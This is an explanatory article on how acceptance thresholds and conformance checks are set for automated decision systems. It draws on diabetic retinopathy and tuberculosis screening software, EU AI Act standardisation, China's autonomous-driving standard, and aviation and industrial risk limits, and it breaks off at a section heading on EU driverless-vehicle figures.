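# Performance and safety standards for automated decision systems: how thresholds are set and how conformance is verified

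## What a standard for an automated decision system has to specify

An automated decision system makes or largely determines decisions without a person working out each one afresh. Such systems drive cars, screen medical images for disease, match faces and rank job applicants. Many contain a learned component, whose behaviour its developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. A performance or safety standard states how well such a system must work before anyone may put it into use or keep using it. Verification, in the broad sense, is any procedure that produces evidence on whether the system meets the standard.

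When people have written a system's rules, an inspector can check the program against them. Developers use machine learning mostly where nobody can write the rule down, as in recognizing a diseased retina, and the resulting component will get some cases wrong. Its standard therefore has to set a tolerable error rate and specify how to count errors. A phrase like "90% accurate" leaves nearly all of that unspecified. A usable standard needs six parts: a measure; an acceptance threshold, which is the value the measure must reach; an operating domain, which is the set of conditions where the threshold applies; a reference for the right answer; a required level of statistical confidence; and the version of the system it covers.

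### One case and its counts

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and clinics photograph patients' eyes to catch it early. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues evaluated a commercial program, DAIRET, at a hospital in Lodi in northern Italy (*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, 2026). The program reads a patient's photographs and returns either "suspected" or "not suspected". The diabetes doctor is meant to refer suspected patients to an ophthalmologist. For the study, an ophthalmologist who could not see the program's output graded the same photographs. Moderate or worse disease counted as "referable", meaning it needed a specialist.

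| Ophthalmologist's grade | Program: "suspected" | Program: "not suspected" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 161 | 705 | 866 |
| Mild | 85 | 75 | 160 |
| Moderate (referable) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 271 | 780 | 1,051 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. For referable disease, it was 25 out of 25, or 100%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 780 out of 1,026, or 76.0%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, here 24.0%. Accuracy, in the narrow statistical sense, is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 805 out of 1,051, or 76.6%.

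If the hospital had required 90% accuracy, DAIRET would have failed, although it missed no referable case. A program that flagged nobody would have passed with 97.6%, because it would have been right about 1,026 of the 1,051 patients, while missing all 25 who needed a specialist. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no" could score about as well. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. Anyone who sets separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity at least has to decide how much of each error to accept.

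### The right answer, the patients and the sample

The 100% sensitivity depends on which cases count as disease. If any retinopathy counts, including the mild form, 185 patients had the condition and the program flagged 110 of them, so its sensitivity drops to 59.5% with the same outputs. A standard therefore has to define the condition and specify who or what determines whether a patient has it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a reference standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition".

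In Lodi, the best available method was grading by one ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years of experience, and another grader might have produced a different table. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, a study at a specialist centre in Singapore, found wide disagreement among human graders, particularly those from outside ophthalmology. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) tested a different program, VeriSee DR, against the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. The program missed four cases that the vote had placed in the two most severe grades, but when the graders reviewed those cases, they changed two of the diagnoses to other eye diseases.

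The FDA advises against correcting the table after such a second look. Re-examining only the disagreements misses the cases where the program and the grader agreed but were both wrong, so the corrected figures are still not valid estimates. Where no acceptable reference exists, the agency wants makers to report "positive percent agreement" with another test instead of "sensitivity", since two tests can agree and both be mistaken.

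The operating domain matters just as much. Among the Lodi patients, specificity for referable disease was 78.0% for those with type 2 diabetes but 50.0% for those with type 1, so the program flagged half of the type 1 patients who did not need a referral. Only 77 of the 1,051 patients had type 1 diabetes, so their results barely affect the overall figure. The clinic also excluded patients with known retinopathy from this screening route, and the sample contained no severe cases, so the study provides no evidence of how well the program detects severe disease. The FDA calls this problem spectrum bias. A study that leaves out part of the range of patients can give a misleading estimate, and if the difficult cases are missing, the estimate is too favourable.

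The domain also includes equipment. The local part of VeriSee DR's training data consisted of photographs from one camera model. Tsai and colleagues tested the system on three other groups of cameras, requiring more than 87% sensitivity and more than 85% specificity, and it passed on all three. They declined to extend the result to any camera they had not tested, and they were right, because a domain lists where the evidence comes from.

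A standard also has to specify whether a threshold applies to the estimate or to the lower limit of its confidence interval, because a program can score well by chance. The method behind a 95% confidence interval yields a range that contains the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. Vassallo and colleagues report that the program caught all 25 referable cases, with a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 86.3% to 100%. A program whose true sensitivity was 86.3% would catch 25 cases in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.863^25), which is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out. If a standard demands "sensitivity of at least 90%" without specifying which figure counts, conformance is open to dispute, because the program passes on the estimate and fails on the lower limit. Five of the 25 cases were women, and with so few cases the lower limit for women is 47.8%, even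 though the program caught all five.

Including more patients would narrow the confidence interval but, as the FDA stresses, would not reduce bias. The analysis in Lodi excluded 33 patients who had no complete grading, 15 of whom the program had not flagged. If one of those 15 had referable disease, the sensitivity would fall to 96.2%, and if all 15 did, it would fall to 62.5%. The second figure is implausible, but it is well below the confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling variation among patients who had a grading.

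### Pass marks, cut-offs and versions

A standard has to specify an acceptance threshold, because without one no system can pass or fail. A sensitivity of 100%, with a lower limit of 86.3%, cannot be judged adequate until someone sets a minimum, and Vassallo and colleagues note that screening programmes and guidelines do not agree on one. The standard also has to give a reason for the threshold. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a system that separates critical from routine cases, concedes that all six numbers in its specification, including a sensitivity of at least 0.91 for critical cases, were set without a source or derivation. The developers met one of the six, a requirement for a million examples, in 130 seconds, while failing the quality checks listed beside it.

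An acceptance threshold is different from an operating point, though the two are easy to confuse. Many systems compute a score internally and act when it exceeds a cut-off, which is called the operating point. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, and the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. DAIRET's maker fixes the cut-off and hides the score. CAD4TB, a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, gives each image a score from 0 to 100. The screening programme chooses the cut-off and sends everyone above it for a sputum test.

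*CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compares sputum test results with the output of three successive versions of the CAD4TB program on X-rays from a rural district of South Africa.

| CAD4TB version | Sensitivity at cut-off 40 | Specificity at cut-off 40 | Cut-off that best matches a radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 |
| 6 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 |
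| 7 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 |

The three versions were about equally good overall at telling sick from healthy, but their scoring scales differed. A clinic that kept a cut-off of 40 when it moved from version 6 to version 7 would have gone from missing 11.1% of the confirmed cases to missing 33.3%. A claim such as "90% accurate at a cut-off of 40" therefore can't be interpreted without the version number. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* describes the same problem in a rival product, whose newer version performs better overall but sends many more healthy people for testing if the clinic keeps the old cut-off.

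The acceptance threshold here is separate from the cut-off. It is the World Health Organization's target for such a test, a sensitivity of at least 90% together with a specificity of at least 70%. Fehr and colleagues found no cut-off on any of the three versions that met this target, but *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, a separate evaluation, found that version 7 did. Both results can be correct, because the studies applied the same target to the same version in different patients. A statement that version 7 "meets the WHO target" is therefore incomplete unless the population is specified.

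A new version of a system can perform better overall but worse on some cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI model for breast screening on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. But 11 of the 737 cancers received the highest score only from the older version.

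### From a component to a system

Screening programs test patients one at a time, so errors per patient are a natural measure. A car or an aircraft operates continuously, so engineers measure its failures per hour of operation. In civil aviation, guidance for small aeroplanes allows failures with minor effects to have an average probability of up to one in a thousand per flight hour, and the limit is stricter for failures with worse effects.

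Such a limit is not directly comparable with the accuracy of a learned component. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how to get from one to the other, using the example of a system that warns pilots on the ground when their aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a rule confirms a sign when the network has found it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. An earlier safety assessment allows this part of the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

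A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten looks hopeless against that limit. But the rule fails only if the network misses at least 7 images of the 12. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of that is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12 − i) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000, which is comfortably inside the limit. Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. A component that is 90% accurate can thus sit inside a system that works 99.99% of the time.

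The calculation assumes that the 12 images are independent, but they are consecutive views of one sign from one moving aircraft. If glare or dirt makes the network miss the sign in the first image, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network finds a sign in either all 12 images or none, its accuracy per image is still 90%, but the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts this. He uses the calculation only to set requirements, and says that tests of the finished component must use real sequences. That seems right, and it means that a score of 90% on shuffled single images does not show that the system meets its limit.

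A component's errors can also do less harm when the rest of the system can catch them. The sign detector backs up a pilot who is already looking out of the window, so a missed sign leads to an incursion only if the pilot misses it too. In Lodi the program missed 75 of the 160 mild cases. Vassallo and colleagues consider this defensible provided unflagged patients stay in the regular screening rounds, where a later photograph can catch disease that has progressed. With the same sensitivity, the program would be more dangerous in a clinic whose patients do not come back.

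### Results and processes

The standards discussed so far are standards of result, which set a value that the system must reach. A standard of process prescribes how people must do the work, such as which analyses to carry out, what to test and what to write down. Aviation uses both. Hardware must meet limits on its probability of failure, while the prevailing guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid such probabilities and require more rigorous development when a fault would have worse effects. Pai expects regulators to ask for both kinds of standard for learned components.

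Reporting rules are a mild form of process standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, by Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) and 36 co-authors, lists the minimum that a study of a diagnostic program must report. It builds on an older guideline, STARD. The EQUATOR Network's STARD checklist includes a table of the test's results against the reference and an estimate of precision, such as a 95% interval. Neither item is a pass mark. Following STARD-AI did, however, lead the Lodi team to state that DAIRET's maker does not document how the program combines four photographs into one output.

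A process standard can cover many uses at once because it need not settle how many errors are tolerable in each. For this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards on accuracy now in preparation to be largely procedural, leaving the hard choices to makers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. But a maker can follow every step of a process standard and still ship a system that errs too often. A standard of result prevents this only as far as testing can measure the result, and testing is often of limited use for failures as rare as those that aviation permits.

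Responsibility is divided among several parties. A legislator sets duties, usually in general terms; the EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". A regulator applies the law and can keep a product off the market. A standards body's expert committees turn the general duties into technical documents. The maker builds the system and gathers most of the evidence about it, and an assessor, which may be an outside body or the maker itself, judges whether that evidence is enough. The user, such as a hospital or an employer, runs the system and has to keep it within its operating domain. Who sets each number varies by product. The hospital in Lodi could not change DAIRET's cut-off, while a tuberculosis programme that buys CAD4TB has to choose one itself.

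## Who fixes the number: legislators, standards bodies and makers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems of all kinds, but its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as education, law enforcement or hiring. Others are high-risk because they belong to products that already need an outside safety check under one of the product laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. Article 9(8) requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

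Neither article contains a number or names a metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the European Commission has explained "accuracy" here as how well a system performs the task it was designed for, which should not be confused with statistical accuracy, the share of correct outputs. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 15 with a sensitivity, an error rate per hour or some other metric.

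### From the Act to the maker

In EU product law, legislators usually set out the results that a product must achieve and deliberately leave the technical detail to European standards. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write those standards at the Commission's request, and their joint committee, JTC 21, handles those for AI. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it is a "harmonised standard", and a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the part of the law it covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence, because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way.

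The standard probably won't contain the missing number either. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says their main job is to make sure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". The legislators have left the decision to a standards committee, and the Commission's own researchers expect the committee to leave it to the provider, with instructions for making it.

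The draft that was supposed to contain those instructions, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists terminology, "high-level horizontal requirements" (the same for every sector), guidance, and a method for adapting these to particular domains. JTC 21 has since given the number 18229-2 to transparency and made accuracy a separate part, prEN 18229-4. The abstract for the new part, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also calls it "not specific to any particular sector". Work on it has barely started. The German standards body's project entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026, the same date DIN gives for robustness. Neither scope statement on accuracy mentions an acceptance threshold,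 and a document that covers both tumour detection and job applications could hardly contain a useful one.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, reports that JTC 21 had 35 documents in development in July. Those closest to Articles 9 and 15 have reached very different stages.

| Document | Subject | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
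| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, open for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | Draft |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026 |

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how an organisation defines, implements and maintains a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable when the Commission cited it in October. It is a process standard, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its system is accurate enough.

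A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the full set of standards was first due in April 2025 and then in August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. With the standards still unfinished, legislators postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and late national authorities as the reason. Articles 9 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems lawfully on sale before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that has sold one unit of a hiring program by then can keep selling the same model.

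The provider of a new hiring program will have to choose the measure, the threshold and the test data. Article 15 requires it to declare the program's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the provider must also use the technical documentation to justify its choice of metrics and state the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people. In most cases the provider then assesses its own conformity. A national market surveillance authority can later disagree and impose a fine of up to 15 million euros, but it will also have no official threshold for judging the program.

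### Four choices and the judgement in each

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the provider's task into four choices and argue that each includes a judgement about whose harm matters and how much. Their running example is a program that checks pictures of moles for melanoma. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 people use such a program, 20 have melanoma, and the maker has to choose between two versions.

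| | Melanomas missed | Healthy people flagged | Share of all outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 | 500 | 95.0% |
| Version B | 1 | 1,500 | 85.0% |

**Choosing a metric.** Version A is clearly better when measured by the share of correct outputs, which weighs both kinds of error equally. A maker who considers a missed melanoma worse than a false alarm can instead count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. Version A then has an error score of 4U + 500 and version B has U + 1,500, so B is better whenever U is greater than about 333. The choice therefore depends on whether a missed melanoma is more than about 333 times as bad as a false alarm, which the test data cannot settle. Some philosophers would reject the question because they think no exchange rate exists between a patient's death and a clinic's time, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that assuming a valid U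 is already a contested moral position.

**Balancing several metrics.** Developers often report recall, which is another name for sensitivity, alongside precision, the share of flagged people who really have the condition. Version A has a recall of 80% and a precision of 3.1%, while version B has 95% and 1.3%. To get a single score, many developers combine the two in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

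The developer sets β, and a higher β gives recall more weight. People commonly read β = 2 as "recall matters twice as much". At that setting version A scores 0.134 and version B scores 0.059, even though A misses four times as many melanomas. Version B scores higher only when β exceeds about 15.5. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, which makes it hard for a developer to build an intended priority into the score and even harder for an auditor to work out afterwards which priority it reflects.

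They favour reporting the metrics separately, which is more transparent but only postpones the judgement. If the maker requires a recall of at least 90%, version B passes and A fails; if it requires a precision of at least 2%, A passes and B fails.

**Choosing representative data.** Test cases should resemble the future users, but the maker has to choose in which respects. For a system that detects melanoma from pictures, two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and two diagnoses make 96 combinations. If the test set has 100 pictures of melanoma, the 48 combinations with melanoma get about two pictures each, which is too few to estimate anything. Developers therefore tend to match each property separately, so the test set has the right shares of women and of dark-skinned patients but perhaps hardly any dark-skinned women. An error that affects mainly that group would not show up in the results.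 A badly drawn sample is a statistical mistake whatever one's values, but when data are scarce, deciding which groups to measure well is a value judgement.

If the maker of a medical program uses human performance as the acceptance threshold, it must still choose whether to compare the program with the average doctor or the best one, and whether the program must outperform that doctor on every metric or just one. The threshold also depends on the program's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. If the program replaces the yearly examination, they would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be enough. One could also argue for a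 threshold above human performance, because patients may find a program's decision harder to contest than a doctor's.

The four choices depend on one another. A recall of 90% on easy pictures may be a less demanding requirement than 80% on hard ones, so an authority that sets only the last choice, the number, and leaves the other three to the maker has little control over how demanding the standard is.

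### A state that writes the requirement itself

In August 2026 China released GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 automated driving systems. A Level 3 system drives under certain conditions but needs a person who can take over on request, while a Level 4 system drives without human input in designated environments. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not cover automated parking. According to TechNode, the standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024.

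China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes rules that state authorities approved for a far narrower product than "AI systems". A numerical threshold might be expected in such rules, but the central requirement, as the article describes it, is that the system be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same driving. The article gives no crash rate for this comparison. Somebody still has to decide which drivers count as qualified and attentive, on which roads, and which crashes to compare.

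Requirements that can be tested as pass or fail concern particular functions. A Level 3 vehicle, for example, must monitor whether its driver is able to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the vehicle must carry out a "minimum-risk maneuver", a predefined sequence that brings it to the safest possible state. A tester can check this by ignoring the request, and the vehicle fails if it simply drives on. Such tests cannot show that a vehicle is as safe as an attentive driver, because serious crashes are too rare to appear in a handful of runs.

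For the broader claim, the Chinese authorities rely on the maker's evidence. Makers must run simulations, field tests and road tests during development. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the March 2026 version, lists an assessment of the "safety case" alongside the conformity tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker writes it, so much of the reasoning about how safe is safe enough begins with the maker, even under a mandatory state standard.

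The difference from the European approach is therefore smaller in numbers and larger in legal force than it first appears. From July 2027 a carmaker must meet GB 44721-2026 and cannot argue that it complies in another way, whereas a provider in the EU can set aside a harmonised standard and make that argument. The comparison is limited because Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to cars in the EU, which have their own approval law. That law's rules for driverless vehicles do include an indicative figure for acceptable risk.

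In an explanation carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), the Chinese ministry responsible also openly describes the standard as a "unified safety entry baseline" that takes account of technical feasibility and industry's ability to adapt. A public authority that sets a requirement this way is weighing both how much risk the public should bear and what manufacturers can manage, and a reader of the standard cannot easily tell which consideration decided a given clause.

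### Who should set the threshold

The main argument for having a public authority set the threshold is legitimacy. An acceptance threshold determines how many people a system may harm in return for its benefits, and those people can fairly claim that someone answerable to them should decide it. A standards committee is only weakly answerable to them. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Trade unions said in slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event that only "professional" standardizers can afford to take part, and that the unions' right to give an opinion has "limited teeth".

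Under pressure to finish delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final formal vote if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, went well. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. Even so, if a union or patient group spots a problem during the enquiry, the two bodies may publish the standard without fixing it.

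Defenders of the system reply that the committees do not have the last word. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it, and Bisconti and Galisai add that independent consultants check how each standard maps onto the law. These checks guard against a standard that departs from the Act, but they are of little use against a threshold that is too low, because the Act contains no level to compare it with. If the committees leave the level to providers, as the JRC expects, the legitimacy objection gets stronger, because the decision then rests with a company that has a commercial interest in an easy test.

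The other argument for a common number is that it would make systems easier to compare. Article 15 requires makers to declare an accuracy level, but an employer may still be unable to tell which of two hiring programs is better if one maker reports precision on last year's applicants and the other reports recall on a different group. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes the Act's robustness requirement because, without more specific guidance, providers must interpret it themselves and may make arbitrary choices. But the employer could compare the programs using a common measure and a common test, even without a common pass mark. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, though according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

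The case for leaving thresholds to sector bodies and makers rests on the variety of uses. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work". That seems right about a single threshold for all high-risk AI, but it does not show that public authorities should not set thresholds. The World Health Organization's target for tuberculosis tests, against which researchers measured CAD4TB, is a public threshold for one use. Variety is a much stronger reason to keep a figure out of the AI Act than to stop a health authority from setting one for tuberculosis.

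A maker usually knows better than any official how often its system fails and in what circumstances. An authority that ignored this knowledge could easily set a threshold that no system can reach or that every system passes. But knowing the error rate does not qualify anyone to decide how much error others should tolerate, so a maker can supply the failure data without also setting the threshold.

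Speed is the clearest argument for letting makers set the threshold. The EU needed a new regulation to move two dates, and an accuracy figure in a statute would be equally awkward to revise as systems improve. A provider can revise its own threshold in an afternoon, but it could also lower the threshold after seeing a disappointing result. Article 9(8) guards against this by requiring the provider to define the threshold before the test, although it doesn't stop the provider from choosing a low one. Standards committees are not much faster than legislators. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, and three years later work on the separate accuracy standard had only just begun.

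Several authors want to divide the task. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards that fix the methods of testing and documentation, with sector "profiles" that add the thresholds. A profile for clinical triage, for example, could take a test method from the general standard and require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated levels of disease in the population. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a similar layering, plus a shared repository where providers can propose new methods, so that the guidance goes out of date more slowly than a printed standard. Under both proposals, setting a threshold would still require a value judgement, but people who know the use in question would make it. The legitimacy of the result would then depend on who sits on the sector committee. The unions' complaint about the cost of taking part would apply here too, perhaps more strongly, because there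 would be many more committees to attend.

The 2026 regulation takes some steps in this direction. It requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and their own product law together. It also removes AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct scope and directs the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, such as medical devices, the Commission may lift individual AI Act duties where the product law already protects people equally well.

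All of these steps build on an existing product law, and a program that ranks job applicants is generally not covered by one. The Act does allow the Commission to adopt "common specifications" for such a program when suitable standards are lacking. Unless the Commission uses that power to set a level, or a sector standard appears by December 2027, the acceptance threshold for a hiring program will be the one its maker chose and wrote down.

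## Deriving a threshold from an accepted level of risk

When a system's failure can kill people, engineers often derive its acceptance threshold from the total risk that people already accept. They divide this total among the things that can go wrong until each part of the system has its own limit. The best-known limit of this kind comes from civil aviation, where a failure that would probably destroy an airliner may have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour.

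### One in a billion

An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, and concluded that systems should cause less than one such accident per ten million flight hours.

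At first they limited only this sum. But checking it meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, which they found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 accidents per hour × 0.1 due to systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10^-9 per hour for each condition

A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud, and it can have several causes.

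The accident rate and the 10% were rough readings of the record, but the 100 was an assumption needed for the division. The training firm Sassofia (2024) says that regulators chose it "arbitrarily". With 1,000 conditions, the same reasoning would have given 10^-10. Accounts also differ on the starting rate. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) begins with about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per ten million hours, which regulators lowered to one to improve on the record. The limit of 10^-7 for all systems together therefore matches the existing rate for systems in one account and is a quarter of it in Vincent's.

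The FAA still uses the values derived for Concorde, with looser limits for failures that do less harm.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10^-3 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

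These limits are approximate. For the two most severe classes, a calculated value up to three times the limit can still pass. But a maker can't satisfy the FAA with calculations alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however rare, so makers have to reach 10^-9 through combinations of failures. In one example, a failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 during a flight, and a hidden fault that can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours has a probability of 4 × 10^-3. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 10^-9. The design still doesn't comply, because the hidden fault alone may not have a probability above 10^-3.

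A design also fails the requirement if experience shows that the catastrophic failure can happen, whatever the calculated probability. The FAA says that the values are not goals for the accident rate, and that it keeps them because safety in service has remained acceptable. That record is good evidence for the method as a whole, including the rule about single failures, but it does not show that 10^-9 would be enough by itself.

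In words, the limit for a catastrophic failure is that nobody expects it to occur during the entire life of all aeroplanes of one type. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 50,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.05 times on average, which fits that description. A hundred such conditions would together cause five accidents on average.

Vincent reported in 2021 that European regulators planned to apply 10^-9 to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities. Such aircraft have no accident record from which to repeat the derivation. He argues that regulators should keep checking the assumptions behind safety assessments against operating data, and says no systematic process for this exists.

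### Rules for choosing the total

Other industries have general rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), an article on car safety from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, mentions several, including ALARP, MEM and GAMAB.

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British safety law. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the rule between two limits. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose adding a sensor to 100,000 cars would cost 500 euros per car, or 50 million euros in total. The maker would almost certainly have to fit the sensor if it would prevent 50 deaths, but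 could probably refuse if it would prevent only one.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a rule described in the European railway standard EN 50126. It starts from the rate at which children aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die, are killed in accidents involving technology, such as transport and machines. The standard puts this rate at 2 × 10^-4 deaths per person per year, and a new system must not raise it noticeably. If up to 20 technical systems affect the same person, each may add a twentieth of that rate, or 10^-5 deaths per person per year. This limit is 2.7 × 10^-8 per hour of exposure for someone exposed to the system for an hour a day, and 1.1 × 10^-9 for someone exposed around the clock.

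GAMAB, from French railways, stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". It requires that a new system carry no more total risk than the comparable system already in use, although the risk from one hazard may rise if the risk from another falls by at least as much. The rule needs no absolute figure, but somebody has to decide what counts as comparable.

These rules can give different results for the same vehicle. A driverless shuttle that is as safe as the bus it replaces passes GAMAB but fails ALARP if a cheap sensor would make it much safer.

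IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, converts a tolerable risk into a safety integrity level (SIL) for each protective function. A function that has to act at most once a year gets a limit on its probability of failing when needed, and one that acts more often or continuously gets a limit on its hourly failure rate.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
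|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

For example, suppose pressure in a chemical reactor would burst the vessel once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shut-off system can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10^-4, which corresponds to SIL 3.

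The failure rates in this table apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay burning out. For mistakes in design and software, IEC 61508 sets requirements for the development process, as aviation standards do. A program can therefore be rated "SIL 3" because it went through a SIL 3 process, even if no one has measured how often it fails.

A learned component doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are not random in the way that a relay burning out is. But as Pai points out, inputs arrive with certain frequencies, and adding up the frequencies of the inputs that the network gets wrong gives a probability of failure. That probability is valid only where inputs arrive with the same frequencies.

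### The EU's figure for driverless vehicles

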